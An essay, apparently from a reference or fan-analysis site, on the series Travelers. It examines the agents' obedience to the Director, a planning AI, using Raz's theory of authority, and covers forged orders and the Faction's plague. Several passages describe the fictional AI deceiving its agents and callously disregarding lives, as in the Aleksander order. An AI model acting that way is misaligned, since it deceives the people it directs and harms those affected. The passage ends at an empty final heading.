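At the start of the ninth episode of season 1, a cabinet secretary named Hayes is jogging with his wife and boasting on the phone about forcing through an oil pipeline. His wife, Traveler 3112, pushes him off a wall to his death. According to the official synopsis quoted by TV, eh?, the Director ordered the assassination and keeps MacLaren "on a tight leash".

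Metawitches' *Travelers Season 1 Episode 9* (2017) gives the fullest account of what MacLaren knows. He finds a sealed black case in his car, about the size of a paperback, with a note telling him to keep it with him at all times. Philip can't find out what is inside. Mrs Hayes, on the way to her husband's funeral, tells MacLaren that he has a flight that afternoon and will be sitting next to Congressman Bishop. She says the case will open during the flight and he will understand then.

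Nobody tells MacLaren that the plane is going to crash. The secrecy has a purpose, since a man who knew might try to warn the airline. But it also means MacLaren sees no harm in telling his wife, Kat, about the flight when she calls. Carly's ex-boyfriend has just told her that MacLaren is having an affair, so she buys a ticket to catch him. If MacLaren had known about the crash, he could have lied to her and kept her off the plane.

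The secret was not well protected, because MacLaren could have learned it at any time by asking Philip, his team's historian. When Carly looks up the flight number to see when MacLaren will land, Philip recognises it at once. According to the Travelers Wiki, the historical record is that Flight 329 to Washington crashed at 2:53 p.m., killing all 141 people on board.

In the air, batteries in the cargo hold catch fire, and the case opens shortly before the crash. It contains a device that creates a protective field around two people and throws them clear. The Director means it for MacLaren and Bishop. MacLaren asks his team how to include Kat, but they can't alter the device. Philip knows that the tail section will stay in one piece, so MacLaren gives Kat his place in the field and climbs into the tail. According to Metawitches, a flight attendant then passes on a message from the Director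 telling him to stay on mission. He ignores it only to save Kat, and leaves the other passengers to die, as the order requires.

Bishop and Kat survive, and a traveler overwrites Bishop at the crash site. Traveler paramedics reach MacLaren, who barely lives. He needs nanites and a new heart, which Trevor has to grow inside his own body. Marcy erases Kat's memory of the day. One viewer on MetaFilter wondered why MacLaren cared so much about Kat before he had relived his host's memories of their marriage, which happens later, during surgery. The episode doesn't explain his motive, though he had already been living with her as her husband for some time.

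Metawitches thinks the Director expected MacLaren to disobey, because the paramedics reached him so fast. But the traveler who enters Bishop says he was expecting paramedics, so they were probably coming anyway. Kat was never on the plane in the original history, so when MacLaren disobeyed, he saved someone who was supposed to live from being killed by the mission.

Bishop's rescue succeeded, but the mission it served failed. The traveler in his body was supposed to rise to higher office. In the original history, Bishop died with an undiagnosed heart condition, so the Director had no record showing that he was a poor choice for a long career. In "11:27" he has a heart attack during his speech, moments before Carly shoots him. According to the synopsis published by Microsoft, the Director ordered the killing, while the Travelers Wiki says that the Faction ordered it by impersonating the Director.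 The wiki is probably right, since the Director was offline around that time. Either way, the original order to save Bishop achieved little, for reasons unrelated to MacLaren's disobedience. Hayes's death may have stopped the pipeline, but MacLaren never finds out.

### Aleksander, saved and then condemned

In the third episode, Philip can no longer bear to do nothing about the deaths he has memorised. His host's roommate died of an overdose beside him in the first episode, and at the funeral the man's mother berates Philip. When a messenger then cancels the team's meeting with an incoming traveler, Philip begs the others to save the man who would have been the host. When they refuse, he invents an order to rescue Aleksander, an abducted Romanian boy, and says it came from a messenger.

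The others have no way to check this, and they don't try. According to MetaFilter, MacLaren and Carly question the couple holding Aleksander, who introduce him as their son Patrick, while Philip and Marcy search the basement and find the body of an earlier victim. MacLaren speaks to the boy in Romanian, and he confirms who he is. Then the Director takes control of him and makes him tell the team they are off mission and must abort.

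MacLaren orders the team to leave. Philip draws his gun and refuses. He tells the others that the couple have already killed two children and will kill Aleksander and three more. In the shootout, the couple wound Philip, and MacLaren kills them both. MacLaren tells Aleksander to say that one man rescued him, and the boy goes into foster care.

MacLaren's behaviour here is the clearest example of obedience in the series. He was willing to save Aleksander as long as he thought the Director wanted it. A minute later he was willing to abandon him because the order had changed, though he had learned nothing new about the boy or his kidnappers.

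The rescue looks like a clear success for Philip until season 3. In "Protocol 3", he receives an order in the middle of the night to personally kill Aleksander by three o'clock the next afternoon, because the boy will grow up to commit terrible crimes. Philip overdoses on heroin. Trevor finds him on the floor, with Aleksander's photographs on the screens, and Marcy revives him. MacLaren decides that his team caused the problem and has to fix it, so he takes over the mission.

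The Game of Nerds' *Travelers S3E3 Review Protocol 3* (2019) gives a longer version of the protocol, which includes the sentence "The lives of others are not your concern, do not interfere." In Metawitches' scene-by-scene recap, MacLaren spends the day interfering in Aleksander's life. Aleksander's mother has died, and he has been moved from one bad foster home to another. His current foster parents don't know or care where he is. MacLaren and Trevor find him in a sinister-looking shed full of animal skins. He traps the animals because he is hungry. When they take him to a diner, the owner throws him out for stealing peanut butter, and MacLaren punches the owner.

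Aleksander offers to find them lunch in the woods. He shows MacLaren the traps his mother and grandfather taught him to set, and cooks him a rabbit. They find a badly injured coyote in another trap. MacLaren shoots it, and they dig it a grave. At three o'clock, while the boy kneels beside the grave, MacLaren points the gun at his back. Before he can fire, Aleksander stands up and says, in the Director's words, "Traveler 3468, mission abort."

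The Director gives no reason. The team guesses that the boy's future has changed because he spent one day with an adult who stood up for him. This doesn't comfort MacLaren, who knows that he would have fired. He asks for a drug to make him forget the day, then undoes its effect by investigating his missing hours. Aleksander goes to a much better home, with a new mother who speaks Romanian.

Philip tells the others that he knows what Aleksander would have become. His claim isn't independent support for the order, because he learned it from a historian update that the Director's own archivists provided. He would therefore be wrong about the boy if the Director was.

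Philip also asks why they didn't get a mission to find Aleksander a good home in the first place. Trevor answers that maybe they did. He says the Director is considering billions of possibilities, and it is "literally impossible for any of us to understand" the steps. When Philip says he hates that, Trevor replies, "Yeah, but you can't argue with the results."

The travelers have no way to tell whether the Director meant MacLaren to kill Aleksander. If it did, it missed a far better solution that took a few hours of kindness. In that case the order was a mistake, which the Director corrected just in time. If it always meant to spare him, the results were excellent, but it deceived MacLaren and drove Philip to an overdose that nearly killed him. A reader of Metawitches suggests a third possibility. The three o'clock deadline gave the boy most of a day with MacLaren, so the Director may have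 been testing whether his future could still change. The same reader compared the order to the story of Abraham and Isaac, but doubted that the Director was as merciful as God. If the boy had been beyond saving, it would probably have expected somebody on the team to kill him. Philip also suspects that the mission is a lesson, while Carly and Marcy don't believe the Director works that way.

The first order, to leave Aleksander with his kidnappers, is just as hard to judge. His future seems to justify it, but Metawitches blames that future on the years of neglect after his rescue, when the team could have looked after him and never did. His kidnappers would also have killed three more children.

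### Raz's test of authority

Joseph Raz's book of philosophy *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) explains when obedience like MacLaren's makes sense. Raz thought an authority should serve the people it directs, so its orders should be based on reasons those people already have. It has legitimate authority over you if following its orders would probably help you act on your own reasons better than judging each case yourself would. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.

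An authority that passes this test does more than give advice. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, her decision is meant to settle the matter, so they can't treat the decision as one more argument to weigh against those she has already heard. Similarly, somebody who obeys only the orders she agrees with gets no benefit from the authority's better judgment. On this account, MacLaren isn't being stupid when he acts on an order without weighing it himself.

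The Director arguably passes the test for some missions. The travelers already want to save the future, and the Director knows far more than they do about how to do that. It can also coordinate people who have never met. None of the travelers who stopped the asteroid Helios could have planned the mission alone. It took MacLaren's team, a cult full of newly arrived travelers, and finally travelers in the bodies of the soldiers who were attacking them.

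But Raz also thought that authority varies with the person and the subject. An expert pharmacologist, for example, may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. Metawitches suggests that the Director is good at asteroids and at predicting large groups, but much worse at predicting individuals. If so, the travelers should defer to it about Helios but be much more sceptical of its predictions about what a hungry boy will become. MacLaren also has reasons that have little to do with the Grand Plan, including what he owes Kat after letting her believe he is her husband. An order that ignores those reasons has less authority over him.

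Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If you add thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and get a whole number, anyone can see that the answer is wrong, even if it is only slightly off. An answer that is off by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes the sum. Raz left open whether an authority's clearly mistaken orders are still binding. An order to shoot an innocent child looks like a clear mistake. In his answer to Philip, Trevor treats it as a sum too long for any human to redo. That defence would work equally well for any order.

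To apply Raz's main test, the travelers would have to compare how things turn out when they obey with how they turn out when they use their own judgment. They can't, because they live through each mission once and never see the future that results. New arrivals bring some news, but their reports conflict. Ellis reports that Shelter 41 survived, while Traveler 4024 says that the future is getting worse. Metawitches defends the Director by comparing the Grand Plan to a recipe, which nobody should judge by tasting it half cooked. That may be right, but it means no bad news could count against the plan until the plan is finished. The team's own disobedience gives them little evidence either. Saving Kat did the mission no visible harm, and the only evidence that saving Aleksander was a mistake came from the Director.

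Raz later addressed this problem in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which argues that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise their belief in its legitimacy is haphazard and they can't rely on the authority to help them act better. By this standard, the Director could be right about everything and still lack authority over travelers who have no good way to find out. They have some evidence, since its records are mostly accurate, but they have also seen it make serious errors about hosts. This evidence is enough to justify following the Director on a mission like Helios, but not enough to justify killing Aleksander.

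### Is the Director a god?

MacLaren's trust goes well beyond this evidence, and the series often describes it in religious terms. The first episode of season 2 is titled "Ave Machina" ("Hail, machine"), which echoes the prayer "Ave Maria". Metawitches jokes about "God the Director".

The strongest religious scene comes in "Ilsa", the first episode of season 3. The FBI and its allies are 23 minutes away from attacking traveler teams worldwide, including MacLaren's. Yates asks Stevenson, the head of the FBI, to call off the attack. She says the Director spoke through her dying mother and gave her a message for him, which is that the bargain he once made on an autumn morning was with the Director, not with God.

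Stevenson understands at once. On that morning he was sitting beside his daughter Claire, who was dying of a rare cancer, when she suddenly said, "I will save her life. But there will come a day of reckoning." She began to recover the next day, and he never told anyone what she had said. He cancels the attack.

Mind Matters' *Travelers Portrays AI As A Benevolent God* takes this scene to mean that the gods people have always believed in don't exist, but the Director does, and is good. The reviewer, Adam Nieri, enjoyed the series but found the scene dogmatic and described it as worship. He is right that the Director takes the place of God in Stevenson's story and that it heals a child after her doctors failed.

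But a god would not need Stevenson's help. The Director saves Claire because it expects to need a favour from her father, and it still comes within minutes of losing its teams. The arrangement is hardly a bargain either, since Stevenson never got to agree to the terms. The Director then uses Yates's mother to claim the favour, and she dies as she finishes speaking. She was already close to death, but Yates had wanted that time with her. In "Ave Machina", as MetaFilter recounts, Traveler 001 tells his therapist that the Director callously disregards the lives of people in the past. He has his own reasons to say so, having fled from it, but these scenes partly support his claim.

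The comparison with religion describes the travelers better than it describes the Director. Trevor's answer about Aleksander is close to sceptical theism, a view in the philosophy of religion. It holds that people who can't see why God allows some terrible event shouldn't conclude that he has no good reason, because human minds are too limited for us to expect to see it. Believers can say this because they already hold that God is perfectly good and knows everything. Trevor can't assume either about the Director. He has seen it put Marcy into a body that was killing her, and he works with Grace, who helped build it.

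Stevenson seems to have stopped believing in his miracle before he hears Yates's message. He tells her that reports of the travelers' advanced technology have been keeping him awake.

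## How can an agent know that an order comes from the Director?

Stevenson had good reason to believe Yates, because her message contained something that only he and the voice at his daughter's bedside knew. Travelers rarely get proof like that. Their orders usually begin with a traveler number, which proves only that the sender knows the number. Otherwise, they assume that an order delivered through a child or by a mind sent into the past comes from the Director, because as far as they know, only the Director can send one in either way.

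An agent who trusts the Director's judgment still needs to know whether an order is genuine. Even if MacLaren is right that the Director always knows best, a forged order could lead him to kill the wrong person. Proof that an order is genuine would also not show that it is wise.

Philip invented an order to rescue Aleksander, and the team learned it was fake only through a message from the Director. That should have been a warning, because the team might never have found out if the Director had been offline.

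### The orders in "Grace"

In the season 1 finale, the Director goes offline for a while because Grace has reset it, and orders arrive that can't all be genuine. A traveler takes over the body of Charlotte, the girl whose transfer misfired in the fifth episode, kills her family, and then tries to kill Grace and Carly. According to Metawitches, Philip insists that the Director must have sent this assassin, since nobody else can send travelers. Grace replies that the Director was briefly offline. Ellis has heard rumours that the Faction was building its own transfer system in Shelter 41.

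Most of the argument concerns the quantum frame, a machine in Ellis's barn that can receive the Director or stored human minds.

| Order | Recipient | Response | Likely sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the quantum frame | Ellis, before the reset | Assembles it in his barn | The Faction |
| Kill MacLaren | Boyd, a traveler in the police | Lets him talk her out of it and fakes the shooting | The Faction |
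| Kill MacLaren | Carly | Points a gun at him and tells him about the order | The Faction |
| Destroy the frame | Trevor, by text message | Picks up an axe, until Ellis threatens him with a shotgun | The Director |
| Destroy the frame | MacLaren, through Ellis, who dies | Picks up the axe, until the FBI bursts in | The Director |

The last column depends on things the characters learn later. At the farm they have to guess, and they guess badly. Ellis and Grace each prefer the explanation that makes their own work look right. Ellis suggests that Trevor's girlfriend could have sent the text. Trevor answers that she doesn't call him 0115, which rules her out but not the Faction. Grace is sure the Faction sent it, while Trevor thinks the Director may have found out what Grace did and contacted him in the only way it could. Ellis trusts his own order because it came "from the director, personally",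 but Grace points out that the Faction could already have corrupted the Director by then.

Boyd and Carly do better when they are ordered to kill MacLaren. Neither can tell who sent the order, but both know him and neither goes through with it. Carly holds MacLaren at gunpoint and asks whether he still thinks she should follow the Director's orders, and he suddenly becomes less certain.

Season 2 makes clear who sent the orders about the frame. Jenny, the Faction member who had been treating Philip's addiction, confesses that the Faction sent everyone it could into the frame (Metawitches, *Travelers Season 2 Episode 5*, 2017). The Faction therefore needed somebody to build it, and the Director had good reason to want it destroyed. It is less certain who sent the orders to kill MacLaren. Metawitches guesses that the Faction wanted him dead because he was so loyal. The Director probably didn't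 send Charlotte after Grace either, since it later thanks Grace for saving its life.

Ellis may also have been telling the truth when he said his order came from the Director. In season 2, the Director stages a trial that exposes Traveler 0029, one of its senior programmers, as a traitor. A programmer at that level could have made the Director issue an order that served the Faction, so Ellis could have been helping the Director's enemies by following a real order.

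The two genuine orders look the least convincing. One is a text, which the Director seldom uses, and the other kills a loyal programmer. MacLaren believes the second one anyway. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 1* (2017) recounts that after the raid, MacLaren begs his FBI partner, Forbes, to destroy the frame but refuses to tell him anything more. Forbes is not yet a traveler and has no reason to act on an unexplained order. The frame survives, and the Faction arrives through it.

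### The plague

The Faction's worst forgery looks like a public health campaign. It begins on the night after the events of "11:27", at Jenny's house. Jenny has been giving Philip eye drops that work as a drug, and his dose has risen from one drop to seven in each eye. Her little sister, Chloe, walks in as a messenger. According to MetaFilter, she tells him to "open memory chain 71985VX and store the following sequence", then recites a long chemical formula. The Faction needs Philip, a historian, to memorize the formula because incoming signals fill recording devices with static.

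Jenny has Philip write the formula on her whiteboard while he is in a trance. Derek, a traveler doctor, photographs it and leaves to make what he believes is an antiviral. Philip wakes up the next morning with a headache and no memory of it, and Jenny breaks up with him.

Two weeks later, the team collects its shots from a couple who are handing them out to travelers at a motor home. A flu that killed 70,000 people in the original history has begun to spread, and the shots are supposed to protect the travelers and stop the virus from mutating. The team also has to inject a flight attendant, a personal trainer and a travel blogger, while other travelers treat targets in Shanghai and Berlin. These people meet many strangers, so they are the right ones to immunise first, but also the best ones to infect if the aim is to spread a virus.

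The supposed antiviral Derek had made was a catalyst that speeds up genetic recombination in the existing flu virus, turning it into a new one. He was the only person in the chain who read the formula and had the training to question it. He noticed that parts of it would be hard to reproduce, but he thought he was working for the Director.

Two weeks later, Boyd brings a dying teammate, Heath, to headquarters. His illness matches no known virus from the present or the future. He bleeds from the eyes, has a seizure and dies. Marcy finds that Trevor, Philip and Carly are infected, while she and MacLaren are immune. Trevor and Carly go back to the motor home and find the couple murdered and the shots gone.

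Marcy estimates that more than 4 million people already have the virus and that 10 million will have it by the next day. Her numbers aren't quite consistent. Cases would have to multiply by about two and a half every day, but she also says that each patient infects two people and that the incubation period is ten days.

The plot comes out because Philip is missing a memory. When Derek arrives to go over the formula with him, Philip remembers the formula but doesn't remember writing it down, which should be impossible for a historian. They trace it to Jenny, who has caught the virus and taken an overdose. Once they revive her, she tells them the mission went exactly as planned. When Grace says the Director would never order such a thing, Jenny asks who said the mission came from the Director.

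Jenny explains that the Faction cut the Director's power after Grace's reset. Without the Director's processing power, nobody could transfer minds from the future, but the Faction could still send messengers. When Carly protests that the team has had missions and received messengers, Jenny replies that messengers are all it has received.

The team could have noticed this earlier. Grace had told Trevor that she wasn't hearing from the Director, and he suggested it might be angry with her or have no work for someone without a team. For months the only new arrivals had come through the quantum frame. The travelers had evidence that something was wrong with the Director, but they looked for reasons for its behavior, as they always had.

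Sources describe the plague's target as either 30 percent of humanity or 2 billion people, and both figures come from the same conversation. Jenny says the virus will preserve 70 percent of the population, which the Faction considers too large, and Philip replies that she is murdering over 2 billion people. The two figures are consistent, since 30 percent of the 2018 world population of about 7.6 billion is roughly 2.3 billion. In the next episode Philip calls the target almost a third of the population. These figures are all for intended deaths. People die in London, Paris and Rome before the cure arrives, but neither Metawitches nor MetaFilter records a final toll.

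The cure presents the same problem as the disease, because the travelers again have to make an unfamiliar substance and inject it into people around the world. After the team helps restart the Director, a formula appears on Marcy's computer with an order that MetaFilter gives as "Synthesize and administer the following treatment immediately". This time the travelers have better evidence of where the order came from. They were expecting the Director to return, and at the same moment new travelers overwrite Jenny and the Faction member who had taken over Forbes's body. The Faction could also overwrite people, using minds stored in the frame, but it had no reason to kill its own agents.

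### Who ordered the attacks in "11:27"?

Jenny's confession also casts doubt on the missions before the plague. In "11:27", Carly has to shoot Congressman Bishop just as a bomb goes off at the agricultural company Galston, so that the explosion will cover the gunshot. An activist named Abby is supposed to carry the bomb, but she changes her mind at the entrance. According to Metawitches, when she returns to the van, she becomes a messenger, orders Trevor to complete the mission in her place, and drops dead.

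Microsoft's synopsis credits the Director with these missions, and they look like its work. Galston's new seed, for example, is related to the invasive weed kudzu and could choke the world's farmland within decades. But SpoilerTV's *Travelers - Jenny/U235* concludes that the Faction had commanded everything the team did that season. Carly and Philip also conclude that every mission since the reset has been for the Faction.

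Jenny never lists the missions, and she would be happy to demoralise the team. But her main claim holds up, because the newcomer in Forbes's body confirms that the Director had lost power. The Director couldn't have sent the orders back to that period after it was revived, either. According to Metawitches' *Travelers Season 2 Episode 6*, Trevor says that messengers cause the same ripples in space-time as travelers, so the Faction's messages had made it impossible for the Director to send orders to that period.

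The Faction therefore almost certainly ordered both the assassination and the bombing, and Microsoft's synopsis describes what the team believed at the time. The episode doesn't show who bombs the laboratory that night, and the Faction's motive is unclear. Metawitches speculates that it wanted the seed's genetic data, which Philip and Trevor had gathered, to help build the virus. It may also have wanted the seed gone, since a ruined planet would be no use to the Faction either.

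This makes Philip's disobedience look much better. He objected only to the plan itself and didn't suspect a forgery. Judging an order on its merits can protect a traveler from a bad order, whoever sent it. But it would not have stopped the plague, because giving people flu shots before an epidemic is a good plan.

### Lies that need no technology

Some of the most successful forgeries involve no signal from the future. During the plague, a Faction member in Forbes's body goes to a secret uranium refinery and tells the two travelers inside that a messenger sent him as backup. They let him in, and he finds out where they keep the uranium and shoots them.

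The team deceives the Faction in a similar way that week. Knowing that the Faction is listening, the travelers pretend to be collecting a nuclear warhead from a naval base. The Faction steals it and discovers too late that it is a conventional one, which Carly detonates. Captain Garcia, the officer who hands over the warhead, asks how it could prevent an epidemic and won't release it until she has seen MacLaren in person. He tells her she is free to contact the admiral. An ordinary traveler who doubts a messenger has no such way to check with the Director.

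Simon, Traveler 004, is even easier to deceive. He developed the transfer technology in the future and set up the travelers' communications in the present, so he ought to know how orders arrive. But his host developed schizophrenia, and he ended up in an institution. Traveler 001, living as Vincent Ingram, persuaded him that his new mission from the Director was to build a transfer machine in the twenty-first century. Sci-Fi TV Rewatch's *Episode 230 Travelers S02E11-12 Simon/001* (2018) adds that Vincent promised the machine would restore Simon's mental health.

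Vincent eventually no longer has to be present, because Simon hallucinates him. Series creator Brad Wright explained in The TeleVixen's *Brad Wright Talks Travelers Season 2 Finale Reveals* that all of Simon's laboratory scenes with Vincent in that finale are hallucinations. Simon's work on the machine is real. Vincent uses the machine to move into the body of his therapist, Dr. Perrow, and leaves his old body for the Director to overwrite, so the Director can also be wrong about who it is dealing with. Metawitches describes a season 3 scene in which Vincent, now in Perrow's body, promises Simon one more surprise from the Director and tells him to keep his eyes closed.

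The crudest forgery comes in the last episode, after the Director has invoked Protocol Omega. A girl steps in front of MacLaren's car, goes to Carly's window, gives them coordinates and bounces away. Metawitches' *Travelers Season 3 Episode 10* describes her as clearly fake, because of how she behaves and because the Director has stopped sending messengers. Carly suspects a trap, but MacLaren insists on going, so she calls Trevor for backup and covers the meeting with a rifle.

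At a marina, an older man claims to be Traveler 001 and offers to surrender if the team will explain Protocol Omega to him. They see through him and call Yates out of hiding. The FBI had arranged the meeting to find out what the phrase meant. Carly's precautions would have been useful if the trap had been dangerous, but she was watching the wrong man. The real 001 had already taken over the body of her ex-boyfriend, Jeff, and had been sitting in the team's headquarters.

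### Why strange orders make forgery easier

A traveler might hope to spot a forged order because it seems out of character for the Director. This works better if the Director's genuine orders rarely look strange. In an invented example, travelers receive 2,000 orders, of which the Faction has forged 100, and 90 of the forgeries look strange. The table compares a Director whose genuine orders look strange 50 percent of the time with one whose genuine orders do so 5 percent of the time.

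| | Puzzling Director | Clear Director |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine orders that look strange | 950 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Forged orders that look strange | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| All strange orders | 1,040 | 185 |
| Chance that a strange order is forged | 90 in 1,040, about 9% | 90 in 185, about 49% |

The forgers are equally clumsy in both cases. But travelers who refused every strange order would reject more than ten genuine orders for each forgery they caught under the puzzling Director, compared with about one under the clear Director. Agents therefore lose their best test for false orders when their planner's real orders often seem senseless.

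The Director's genuine orders in the series tend to be puzzling, as with MacLaren's flight and the cancelled killing of Aleksander. So when travelers receive an order to kill a team leader or blow up a laboratory, its strangeness is little evidence that it's fake.

Secrecy also affects the other important number, how common travelers think forgery is. At her trial, described by Metawitches, Grace admits that she wrote Protocol 2. She argues that teams who heard about every change in the future would complete far fewer missions, because they would be afraid of harming the people they left behind. Her worry is reasonable, but MacLaren testifies at the same trial that, because of Protocol 2, his team knew nothing about the Faction when Grace arrived. Travelers who have never heard of a forger have no reason to look for forgeries. If they knew enough to suspect that half of all their orders were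 false, a strange order would have a 64 percent chance of being forged, even with the puzzling Director.

The example also makes forgeries easier to detect by assuming that they look strange more often than genuine orders do. If both looked strange equally often, a strange order would be no more suspicious than any other, and the chance that it was forged would stay at 5 percent. The forged plague order was even harder to detect, because it didn't look strange at all.

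A secret password for each traveler would help more than looking for strange orders. It would have kept the false Forbes out of the refinery unless he had stolen the password, but it wouldn't have helped against 0029, who could have worked from inside the Director.

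## Why do the Faction and Traveler 001 rebel, and how good is their case?

The people who founded the Faction are probably alive because of the Grand Plan. In the history that MacLaren's team remembers, Shelter 41 collapsed at six in the morning, which MacLaren blames on a structural flaw and the weight of the ice. In the history that Ellis and Grace remember, the roof held, and the shelter's residents started a movement to bring down the Director. Metawitches transcribes the scene in the season 1 finale where the two groups compare memories, and Grace concludes that the team's work has changed history more than anyone had thought.

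Nobody in that scene knows which mission saved the shelter. Metawitches guesses that stopping the asteroid left more people alive, who then built stronger shelters. An early version of the Travelers Wiki page on the Faction ruled out the asteroid mission because it blamed the Faction for kidnapping the team in "Room 101", the fifth episode, which takes place before that mission. Season 2 reveals that Traveler 001 was behind the kidnapping, so the asteroid mission could still be the one that saved the shelter.

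The Faction member in Forbes's body doesn't accept that he owes the Director anything. In "U235", Philip recalls a future in which everyone in Shelter 41 was dead, and Forbes doubts that it was ever real, according to Metawitches. His doubt is understandable, since nobody from his history remembers or has a record of a collapse. Even if Philip is right, the debt is questionable, because the Director may not have meant to save the shelter, and saving people wouldn't give it the right to run their lives.

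### The case for letting people decide

The Faction's members never make their whole case in one speech, but their remarks across several episodes add up to an argument:

1. A species should decide its own fate.
2. The Director's plan has not made the future better.
3. The people who bear the risks of a plan should be the ones who choose it.
4. Therefore people should take control away from the Director.

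*'Travelers' Season 2* (Global News, 2017) describes the claim about the species as the Faction's basic belief. When Ellis explains it to the team, Marcy answers that this kind of division got humanity into trouble in the first place. She may be correct, but people can have a right to make their own decisions even if they make them badly. Loyalists have a better argument, which is that humanity has already decided. Human programmers built the Director, a whole society accepted its rule, and people can freely hand a difficult job to something that does it better.

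The weakness in this reply is that the choice was made long before MacLaren was born. Metawitches points out that the younger travelers have never lived any other way and can't imagine doing so. Their loyalty shows that they accept the arrangement, but nobody seems to have offered them an alternative. In the new history, many people clearly don't accept it.

The Faction also has evidence that the plan isn't working. Grace, who doesn't support the Faction, admits that diverting the asteroid had "basically no effect on the future". In the season 3 episode "Philip", a Faction member named Dawn asks Philip how he can't see that his way isn't working, and he replies that the Director isn't giving up. Metawitches objects that a machine programmed to continue can't give up, so its persistence isn't evidence that it is succeeding.

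Philip could have pointed to Shelter 41 instead. Thousands of people who died in his childhood are now alive, including some who object to the plan. He could also have said that the plan isn't finished. According to Grace, it was taking longer than originally projected, so the Director sent a team to refine uranium that would keep it running. This defence is less comfortable because a planner that can keep extending its deadline is very hard to prove wrong. But the Faction's argument has a gap too, because the Director's failure wouldn't show that people would do better, and people made the world that the Director is trying to repair.

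The Faction's best argument is about risk. Travelers die on missions they don't understand, and each mission could erase the people they left behind. Historians have a particularly good reason to complain. In his recorded confession in the season 2 finale, transcribed on MetaFilter, Philip explains that the programme chooses historians as infants and develops their minds for the work. The traveler in Kyle's body, also a historian, has realised that the updates will eventually kill him. Philip tells him that he took an oath and knew what he signed up for. Carly competed for her place, so that would be a good answer to her, but it doesn't work well for someone chosen as an infant.

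A much better reply from loyalists is that the risks extend beyond the shelters. Changing the past affects everyone who lives between the twenty-first century and the Director's time, and nobody can ask them all. If everyone at risk should have a say, then no single group, including the Faction, may act alone. Somebody still has to decide, and a machine built to help everyone might be fairer than whichever group seizes control. The Faction's own conduct makes this reply look stronger.

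### Why kill 30 percent of humanity?

Jenny defends the plague by arguing that overpopulation is the greatest threat to the twenty-first century and that the Director wasn't capable of seeing "the natural solution". Dawn makes a similar case a season later, when she asks Philip whether one mass culling at the turning point might have changed everything for the better. Both women see mass killing as the alternative to the Director's many small changes, which they think have failed.

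Metawitches suggests another motive. The Faction knew somebody would eventually repair the Director, so it wanted to take a bold step that nobody could reverse. This is speculation, but it fits the rules of time travel, since the Faction's messengers had put the start of the plague out of the Director's reach.

An irreversible step ought to be taken with more care than usual, but the Faction took this one after cutting the power to the only machine that could have forecast the results. Metawitches lists several ways it could have gone wrong. Leaders would have died along with everyone else, wars could have broken out over the countries they left behind, and grieving survivors might have had more children. The Faction was prepared to kill 30 percent of 7.6 billion people, or more than 2 billion. That would have left about 5.3 billion, which was the world's population in 1990. Humanity took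 only 28 years to grow from there to 7.6 billion, so the reduction might have lasted only a generation.

Jenny tries to reconcile this with self-rule in two ways, but neither works. She says that everyone who dies, including her, will have made a great sacrifice. Jenny can choose to sacrifice herself, but the others never agreed to die. In "U235" she also says that twenty-first-century lives don't matter, because in her time these people are all dead already. By that reasoning, anyone born after Jenny could justify killing her. She is also inconsistent about this. In the same conversation she calls the loyalists' use of dying hosts "opportunism" and considers it unethical, which makes little sense if the hosts' lives count for nothing.

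The plague contradicts self-rule, since a small group chose death for billions of people without asking them. To justify it, the Faction would have to show that the deaths would save more people in the long run, which is the sort of calculation it doesn't trust the Director to make. Jenny boasts to Philip that her side ignores protocols and unnecessary limitations, but when he accuses her of murdering 2 billion people, she quotes Protocol 1, "The mission comes first."

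Viewers have complained that they can't tell what the Faction wants. Donahue (2018), in *Finished Travelers Season 2… What Now?*, understands the objection to following a computer blindly and the reasoning behind the flu, but he can't see how anything else the Faction does would help the future. The complaint is fair. The old Travelers Wiki page noted after season 1 that nobody had said what sort of government would replace the Director. Jenny and Dawn both argue that people should be in charge, but neither describes how people would make decisions or what would happen to those who disagreed.

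### The historians in "Philip"

The Faction comes closest to living up to its principles after it kidnaps at least seven historians from their update in season 3. Dawn, who is holding them in a disused juvenile detention centre, brings Philip a sandwich and tries to reason with him. Sci-Fi TV Rewatch's *Episode 285 Travelers S03E06 Philip* (2019) notes that she professes to want the same thing as the Director's teams. She reminds Philip of the historian who died beside him that morning and warns that the Director will overwrite him too when he is no longer viable. She wants to put the historians' knowledge of the future to good use.

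Then she lets Kyle share Philip's cell. Kyle says he has been listening to the Faction and has given it the TELL of a man who is about to die, so that it can prove its sincerity. Dawn brings in a screen, and they watch somebody pull the man out of the path of a car at the last second. She tells them that historians who work with the Faction don't have to carry the burden of what they know, because they can act on it.

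The offer suits Philip especially well. In The Game of Nerds' version, Protocol 3 requires travelers to avoid any position in which they might have to save a life. As a historian, Philip has memorised people's deaths, so he is always in that position. Kyle also brings up Aleksander and insists that Philip was right to save him. By now Philip has seen the order to kill the boy, and he says that he created a monster.

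The rescue is a better argument than anything Dawn says. She doesn't need a theory of history to justify it, and nobody has to die for it. A loyalist could object that the man's survival will change the future in ways nobody has calculated, or that the Director may have needed him as a host. The Faction has also erased the traffic camera footage, which makes it harder for the Director to learn what happened. These worries are reasonable, but they are guesses about distant effects, while the man in the road was certainly about to die.

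Kyle had almost certainly joined the Faction before he sat down in the cell, and he staged the test for Philip's benefit, although the episode seems to show the rescue winning Kyle over. While Hall, the leader of Kyle's team, is dying at headquarters, MacLaren's team recovers images from his memory. They show that Hall was trying to escape earlier from the abandoned school where the update took place when Kyle shot him. Dawn herself then weakens the effect of the test by adding that the Faction could force the historians to tell what they know, but would prefer them to do it voluntarily.

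Luca, Hall's last surviving teammate, is the more convincing convert. The Director has suspended Protocol 3 for members of the Faction, so Hall wants to shoot the kidnappers on sight. Luca suggests talking to them, and says Hall would do what they are doing if he were in their place. But Luca leaves Hall to die, and later he and Kyle are about to kill Philip when Carly shoots them both.

Dawn tries to stop another gunman from shooting Philip. Philip tells her that he won't kill her and that she will face the Director instead. She asks how that is different, and he has no answer. The Director had already dealt with Jenny and Forbes by overwriting them.

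Metawitches thinks Dawn got through to Philip, though not enough to make him join the Faction. That seems about right. The rescue gives him a good reason to question Protocol 3 but no reason to trust the Faction, because anyone who thinks a stranger's life is worth saving from a car should be horrified by the plague.

### Traveler 001

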